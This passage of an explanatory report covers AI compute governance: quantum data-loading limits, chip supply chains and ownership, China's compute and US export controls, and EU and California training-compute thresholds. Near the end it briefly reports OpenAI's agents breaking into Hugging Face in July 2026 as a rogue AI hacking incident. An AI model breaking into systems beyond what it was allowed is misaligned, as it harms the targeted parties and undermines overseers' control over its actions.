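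A single rotation can take many operations, because the computer has to check every qubit of the address to pick out one position. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, compiled the method for a list of only 512 positions. Processing 1,024 samples took about a million two-qubit gates, or roughly 1,000 per sample. Combining repeated samples cut the total to 398,000 in the best case. At Helios's error rate, a circuit of even that length is far too long to run without error correction, though better compilation should shorten it.

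The computer must also accept new data during a calculation without disturbing its quantum state. Most current quantum computing services run programs that users submit in advance. Markidis adapted the method to run as such a program, but an ordinary computer then has to store a summary of the samples and the finished circuit, so the proved memory advantage no longer applies.

Markidis found that a task may need fewer samples than an accurate lookup does. In an error-free simulation that matched related DNA sequences, 8,192 samples were enough to find a correct match 99% of the time. The dataset contained 16,288 short fragments, about twice the number of samples.

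### When memory is the scarce resource

Zhao wrote in the Quantum Frontiers blog post *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models. Zhao also claimed that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary computer built from every atom in the observable universe, but that seeing this would require a dataset and a running time on the same scale.

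Training a language model rarely involves the shortage the theorem assumes. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier training example take up about 45 terabytes at 3 bytes each. They fit on a few hard disks, and the developer can read them as often as necessary. Developers use thousands of chips for such a run mainly for their arithmetic rather than their memory.

Memory often limits text generation, but each token a model generates depends on billions of stored numbers, far more than a measurement of 60 qubits could reveal. Quantum oracle sketching works because a classification needs only a small piece of information about the whole dataset. Nobody has shown that the next token can be found in the same way.

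Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on quantum oracle sketching, speculate about a different use, in which a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits would sit beside a language model and record everything that passes through it. Users could ask the module only certain questions, and only a limited number of times.

Voronova (2026), in *Four Ways to Stream*, shows how severe such a limit can be. Each question asks whether two stored bits are equal (their parity), for one pair from a given set. Reading an answer destroys the quantum state. If all the data arrive before the questions, the number of qubits must grow in proportion to the number of questions, at least up to about the square root of the number of stored bits. A small quantum memory can answer many questions only if the same data keep arriving, so that it can rebuild its state. Data such as a user's past conversations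 don't normally repeat. The classifier of Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem because one compact ordinary model can answer all the questions the classifier allows.

Memory is scarcer in some scientific experiments. According to Quantum Frontiers, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, produces petabytes of data an hour, and researchers may keep only one event in 100,000. A quantum computer that learned from the full stream could save them from repeating expensive experiments. But even one petabyte an hour is about 280 gigabytes a second, and a machine that handles 10,000 samples a second could keep up only if each sample held about 28 megabytes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that slow data loading may remain a barrier even for future quantum computers.

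## Who owns the chips and who can be denied them

Frontier AI models still train and run on digital chips, so a government that wants to influence AI through hardware has to deal with the companies that make and own those chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument that governments can influence AI this way.

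### The argument for governing AI through compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these for a government to act on:

- Compute is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses as much power as tens of thousands of homes.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's.
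- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, so only a few companies can supply advanced chips.

Algorithms are much harder to control than chips, because anyone can easily copy a published one. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues argue that a government could regulate compute to see who is building advanced AI, steer chips towards some uses and enforce rules by denying compute to developers who break them.

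The argument also assumes that capability depends on compute. If a small group could build a dangerous model with a few chips, controlling large clusters would achieve little. Sastry and colleagues note that language models' prediction errors fall smoothly as training compute grows, and that the first groups to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. But they acknowledge that some specialised models do impressive things with far less compute, and that prediction error is an unreliable guide to performance on a particular task.

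At the frontier, the size of a single training run is less informative than it used to be. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and such a run uses a small part of the compute the company pays for. The rest includes the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The assumption therefore holds better for a developer's total compute than for any one run.

### The supply chain

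Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but don't manufacture them. They send most of their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold the model's weights and pass them to it. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. TSMC prints the finest patterns on a die with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

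| Stage | Main companies for leading chips | Chinese alternative in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC, with about half the transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, about two generations behind |
| EUV lithography | ASML | None; SMIC uses older machines and exposes each layer several times |

According to figures from 2020 to 2023 cited by Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips for other companies, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia now faces more competition. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished products, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their estimated combined computing capacity equals that of 2 million H100s, twice the previous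 quarter's figure and roughly a third of what Nvidia ships in an average quarter.

TSMC also makes the TPUs, so competition among designers has not reduced the dependence on TSMC, ASML and the memory makers. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss a growing share of AI compute, while limits on EUV machines or memory would affect every designer. These limits would also last longer, because a rival designer can enter the market within a few years, but EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

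### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It divides chip makers' sales among owners using company disclosures, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centres. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. This comparison ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips.

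Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of these came from TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four hyperscalers relied mainly on Nvidia chips.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% of the compute operating at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models and the systems that choose which adverts and social media posts people see. A government could therefore reach most frontier developers through a few cloud companies, but a rule covering all of those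 companies' chips would also affect many other users.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share vary because they measure different things:

| Measure | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, leaving out smuggled ones, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |
| All the compute available to China, including rented and smuggled chips | About 14% |

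Epoch AI's ownership data give the lowest figure. The 10% comes from customs records and production data, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of compute ended up in the United States over the same period. The widest measure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), against a world total of 20 million in the table. The top of that range is slightly below Google's holdings.

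Renting chips abroad is China's largest legal way around US chip restrictions. In April 2026, US rules still generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, according to Epoch AI. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

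Rented chips are easier to deny to someone than exported ones, because a cloud company can cut off a renter at any time, but a seller cannot easily take back a chip. This holds only if the cloud company knows who its customer is and a government can make it act. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that in November 2026 the US government and US AI companies acted against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the use of US models' outputs to train Chinese models.

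### Huawei's position

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which in 2025 overtook it as the largest source of new AI computing power in the country. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its total output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates most favorable to Huawei, the share would be only 6%.

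Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, much of it from stockpiles. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up that stock in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because by then the slower speed of its chips would matter more.

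Huawei's chips are more competitive in memory speed than in arithmetic. The new Ascend 950DT has half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers. At an assumed price of $20,000, it offers less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. It should therefore compare best at generating text, where memory bandwidth often limits speed. Huawei also links 384 chips into one system, which partly makes up for each chip's weakness, but it has difficulty making enough chips.

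Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has roughly 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026). The world's largest data centre in August 2024 had about as much compute as Horinger has now, so by this measure Huawei is two years behind. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

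Even with only 7% of the largest site's compute, a site equivalent to 81,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, because their less mature software uses less of their speed. But export controls have not kept China from owning a site that could train a model with as much compute as most of the 2026 Claude models. The controls do more to limit how many such training runs and experiments Chinese developers can run, and how many users they can serve.

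The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so that shipment would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. For the next few years, China's supply therefore depends more on what the United States allows than on Huawei's progress. In the longer term, the controls could undermine themselves by guaranteeing Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia.

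### How the choice of chip shifts power

Most AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which officially supports only Nvidia's chips. A developer that loses access to those chips therefore has to rewrite and retest the parts of its programs that control the hardware, and also loses computing speed. The equivalent software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

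The same dependence lets Nvidia charge high prices, which gives its largest customers a reason to design their own chips. Google can run its models on its TPUs without paying Nvidia's margin, and can also rent or sell the chips. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to expand its use of Google's data centres by several gigawatts, and signed a similar deal with Amazon. Amazon aims to have a gigawatt of its Trainium chips running for Anthropic by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions reports that Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 instead of only renting them.

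OpenAI signed a cloud deal with Google in 2025 and one with Amazon in February 2026. Google rents out Nvidia chips as well as its own TPUs, so the Google deal alone doesn't show that OpenAI has moved its models to TPUs.

These arrangements make the developers less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on cloud companies, some of which are also competitors. Google, for example, sells its own Gemini models. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A competitor could decline to renew such a contract. Buying TPUs would protect Anthropic from that, though it would still need Google for software support and the next generation of chips.

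### The falling price of a given capability

A developer with too few chips today may not need as many later. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

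Prices fall fastest when a capability is new. The rate starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold after two years, perhaps because the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year.

These are costs of running models. Training costs have fallen too, but the examples are older. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year.

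If costs fall by a constant factor each year, the delay that exclusion causes is

delay in years = log(shortfall) / log(yearly fall in cost),

where the shortfall is the cost of a capability today divided by what the excluded developer can afford.

| Shortfall | Costs fall 13-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 34 months | 50 months |
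| 1,000 times | 32 months | 52 months | 75 months |

Each tenfold increase in the shortfall adds the same number of months, so even very strict controls cause only a limited delay. For training, the slower rates on the right are probably the better guide. The delay would be longer if the leaders kept their best methods secret, because the excluded developer would have to find them independently.

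The delay caused by denying someone chips would be shorter if a model's weights were published, since a user then needs only enough hardware to run the model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. Recent forecasts of the delay for China are also in months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that pressures including the US measures of November 2026 could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. This evidence suggests that denying someone chips delays a capability by months or a few years but doesn't prevent it.

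### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs help the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer do more with the same budget. Suppose one company spends $1 billion on training and another spends $10 million. If methods and chips together become ten times as efficient, the smaller company can train a model that used to cost $100 million, and the larger one can train a model that would have cost $10 billion. The larger company still has 100 times the effective compute and will normally reach new capabilities first.

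Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they might seem, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

How much this reply helps a government depends on why it wants to deny others chips. If it wants better AI than a rival has, it can still achieve that as costs fall. The leaders may even pull further ahead, because their spending has grown faster than other developers' and they can keep some improvements to themselves. But a lead is worth less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer gives a useful advantage on that task.

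Staying ahead is not enough to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone who might misuse it. A model that can help design a biological weapon is still dangerous when a better model exists. The value of exclusion then depends on how governments and companies use the delay it creates. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use it to prepare defences, for example by having their models find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This is more promising for software than for biology, where an attack may be much easier than a defence.

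### Concentrated power and public compute

The concentration that makes compute governable also gives a few companies and governments power over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues count this among the main risks of their proposal. A government that can deny chips to a reckless developer can also deny them to a political opponent or an ally's industry, and a cloud company can favour its own models over a customer's.

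Use of compute may also become more concentrated. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, not meant as a forecast, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI compute and increase their supply 33% faster each year than the world as a whole. They would then use about 80% of the total within five years. Such growth would soon require enormous investment, since total spending on AI data centres and chips was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

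One response is public compute, in which a government buys or rents chips and gives researchers and small companies access to them. This also lets the government favour work the market neglects, such as safety research. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. JUPITER in Germany, which the European Union helped to fund, has about 24,000. Together they have well under 1% of Google's capacity. JUPITER could in principle complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, but only if every other user stopped work. Schemes of this size can support academic research and the testing of existing models, but not a public competitor to the frontier developers.

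China's programme is much larger and has a different purpose. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a state project, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", that aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 billion billion operations a second on 32-bit numbers in 2025. The target covers computing in general, so it cannot be compared directly with counts of AI chips. A programme like this may spread access among companies and regions while increasing the state's control over who gets it.

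Sastry and colleagues propose that governments limit their controls on compute by exempting small-scale computing, protecting users' privacy, regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover, and using the controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance. These limits would protect most ordinary users, but the largest developers would still depend on a few chip makers, cloud companies and governments.

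## Counting computation in law

The case for governing AI through compute assumes that officials can measure compute. Lawmakers have chosen different measures. The European Union and California count the operations used to train a model. US export rules are based on a chip's speed and, for quantum computers, the number of qubits and their error rate.

### The EU and California thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The main legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers can contest the presumption.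 The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its dataset.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of expecting that it will. The notice must include the estimated compute and how it was estimated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission's full enforcement powers began in August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

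California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. The developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

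SB 53 gives officials no power to extend the law to a model below its compute threshold. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections by excluding models under the threshold, raising the revenue limit from $100 million and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

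The threshold of 10^26 operations had already appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above that size, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

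Outside analysts disagree about which models California's law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above the computation used for any current model, while the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models above it. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 supports the second view.

### How a developer estimates its total

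Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two approaches to counting training computation. The hardware-based approach calculates it from the chips and the training time, as outsiders' estimates do. For example, running 4,000 H100s for 46 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The architecture-based approach calculates it from the model's design, usually with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens gives the same total.

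The formula can undercount the computation that chips perform because it leaves out calculations they repeat to avoid storing the results. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

The total has to include more than the initial training. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* also lists synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Suppose a larger model, using 400 billion parameters per token, wrote 3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. Suppose also that the developer then used reinforcement learning, in which the trained model wrote 4 trillion tokens of attempted answers and learned from all of them.

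| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Writing the synthetic text | 2 × 400 billion × 3 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Writing the attempted answers | 2 × 70 billion × 4 trillion | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Learning from them | 6 × 70 billion × 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The initial training is well below the EU threshold, but the total is just above it. If the estimate is off by 30% in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^25, so an honest developer could end up on either side of the threshold.

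SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue for leaving out the second row of the table, which is 22% of the total. Neither rule normally counts failed runs or the small experiments that lead to a good training method, though these can take far more compute than the final run.

### Distillation, precision and long answers

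A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Under the EU guidelines, the small model's total includes the computation used to train the larger one, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the larger model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one took another 6 × 10^24, the small model's total is 2.06 × 10^26 FLOP. The same rule applies to quantised models, whose weights the developer has rounded to fewer bits.

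SB 53 counts a developer's modifications to a "preceding foundation model". This seems to cover quantisation, which keeps the original weights in a coarser form. A distilled model has entirely new weights, so its developer could argue that only the 6 × 10^24 operations count. A company that distils a competitor's model by sending it questions usually doesn't know how much compute the original took, so it could not report a reliable total under either rule.

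Both thresholds count an operation on 4-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. This is reasonable for a given model and dataset, because the number of operations hardly depends on the precision, but it makes the total hard to infer from the hardware. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas older chips are only twice as fast. A cluster of Rubin chips that could do 5 × 10^25 operations in a month at 16 bits could therefore do 2.2 × 10^26 at 8 bits. An inspector who knew only that the cluster had been in use for a month could not tell whether the training run had crossed California's threshold.

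The two laws also define an operation differently. SB 53 counts integer operations, while the AI Act counts only operations that involve floating-point numbers. A model trained largely in integer arithmetic might therefore have a lower total under the AI Act than under SB 53. Developers normally train current models in floating-point formats, so the difference hasn't yet mattered much.

Computation after training doesn't count towards either threshold, even when it determines what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that no model could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. For a model that uses 70 billion parameters per token, 30 million tokens take about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train it.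 Counting inference towards the thresholds would therefore not help a regulator spot a model being used this way.

### Speed limits on exported chips

US export rules restrict AI chips mainly by their "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

If a chip supports several number formats, its highest TPP counts. The speed used is the chip's theoretical peak on ordinary matrices, not the higher figure that manufacturers advertise for matrices with many zeros. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its 8-bit speed gives almost the same figure, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2,368.

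The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The H100 and H20 both have dies of about 814 square millimetres, so their densities are 19.4 and 2.9 respectively. Without this measure, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. A 200-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,000 would be under the TPP limit of 4,800, but its density of 20 would bring it under the controls.

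The Commerce Department set these limits for data-centre chips in October 2023:

| Control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less strict | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H20 fell just outside all four rows. Its TPP was 32 below the limit of 2,400, and its density was too low for the last row.

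TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so lower precision doesn't automatically raise a chip's TPP. Nvidia's B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, and its TPP is 36,000 in both cases. But a month of 4-bit training on the same chip would count four times as much towards the EU and California thresholds as a month of 16-bit training.

TPP also leaves out memory and the links between chips. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links. The 2023 revision dropped the link test. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had much slower arithmetic than the H100 but more memory bandwidth, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. By the calculation in the section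 on chips, an H20 could generate 57 tokens a second for a single user of a 70-gigabyte model, compared with 48 on an H100.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and link bandwidth. In August the government agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25%.

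In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule set two new limits for chip exports to China, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips below both limits still needed a licence, but officials would decide case by case instead of presuming a refusal. The H200 qualified, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The B200 exceeded both limits. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States, show that the sales would not cause shortages for American buyers, and limit the volume sold to China to at most half the volume sold in the United States.

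The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold that defined a restricted chip in 2022. The technical limits now mainly determine which chips US officials may consider for licences. The number of chips that reach China depends on the licences they grant and on the Chinese government, which discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 even after the US government had agreed to allow sales.

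### Qubits and error rates

The United States controls quantum computers separately. A rule of September 2024 uses the number of working, connected physical qubits and the error rate of a standard two-qubit operation, the controlled-NOT gate. A machine needs a licence if its error rate is at or below the limit for its size:

| Physical qubits | Highest error rate that the control covers |
|---|---|
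| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

The rule uses a sliding scale because a small quantum computer is useful only if its qubits are very good, while a large one may become useful through error correction even if its qubits are worse. But the steps produce odd results. The rule doesn't cover Quantinuum's Helios, which has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08%, but a machine with two more qubits and the same error rate would need a licence.

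The test does not account for speed, although Google's Willow is far faster than Helios. It also does not account for logical qubits, which will matter more than physical ones for long calculations.

### Whether an analog multiplication or a quantum gate counts

An analog memory cell multiplies a voltage by a conductance. Neither value is stored as an integer or a floating-point number, so on a literal reading the EU and California thresholds do not count this multiplication. A regulator could count the digital operations that the multiplication replaces, but neither law specifies how to do so or what precision to assume. The 2022 export rule treated each analog circuit operation as 8 bits long. The 2023 version refers only to chips with digital processing units.

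A quantum gate has no obvious digital equivalent. If each gate counted as one operation, the billion three-qubit operations needed for the FeMoco calculation would be 10^-17 of California's threshold. If a gate instead counted as the work an ordinary computer would need to simulate it directly, one gate on Helios would exceed the threshold by a factor of thousands, even if it did nothing useful. Its 98 qubits have 2^98 amplitudes, or about 3 × 10^29, and a single gate can change all of them.

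Neither method would be a good guide to what a model could do. Lawmakers chose operation counts because there was evidence that digital neural networks performed better with more training compute. There is no comparable evidence for quantum models.

### Anthropic's figures

The strongest evidence against relying on California's threshold comes from models trained on digital chips. Anthropic reported in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, even counting reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does. Kaplan added that many took "considerably less".

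These models are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53, although some advanced the frontier when they came out. The law requires no transparency reports for them and only encourages incident reports. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, but its duties to report on individual models apply only to those above that threshold. Many of the others should exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, though Anthropic did not say how many do.

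According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to attract attention may soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods would cut this to a third, so a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, and he had to lower his estimate for earlier Claude models after the announcement. If he is right, the same threshold could still cover the most dangerous models for now, but with almost no margin.

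### What else could trigger the duties

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer plans it before starting, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at the rental price assumed earlier, so hardly anyone will cross that threshold by accident. But training compute is hard for outsiders to verify, as the disagreement between Brookings and the United States Studies Centre suggests.

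A trigger based on capability would address the concern more directly, but regulators could test for it only after at least part of the training. The result would also depend on how hard the testers try. With a budget of 10 million tokens, for example, every model in AISI's cyberattack test would have looked harmless.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, takes fewer resources to calculate. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year after that, an acceleration that a fixed compute threshold would not have revealed.

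Loss has weaknesses of its own. Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Developers could also manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still score badly because it would mispredict every Z in the test text. They support limits on loss, but prefer other ways to slow development.

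The remaining option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. SB 53 partly does this through its revenue test, but only for companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. A company's spending includes the experiments and discarded runs that a model's compute total leaves out, and Anthropic's compute bill is many times the cost of one run. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a California bill introduced in December 2026 that would apply to developers who spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one model with over 10^25 FLOP. They support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

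Spending thresholds would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply, and companies could try to avoid them by reclassifying research costs. But companies already keep audited accounts, and a billion dollars of spending is much harder to hide than the details of one training run. Combining a spending threshold with a lower compute threshold, as SB 27 does, would cover Anthropic whether or not its next model took 10^26 operations, and would leave out universities and nearly all start-ups.

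Changing who SB 53 covers would not fix every gap in the law. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories of critical incident require injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale, regardless of how much compute the model took. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies.

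Compute thresholds are still useful as a first filter, provided that officials can also regulate models below them. The EU's rules allow this, since the Commission can designate a smaller model, and a developer can contest the presumption for a larger one. California's law doesn't, so its threshold has to be set at the right level. Lowering it to 10^25 operations would cover more of the 2026 Claude models, but only for a time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations to reach would take 10^25 in about two years.

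## Monitoring chips and data centres

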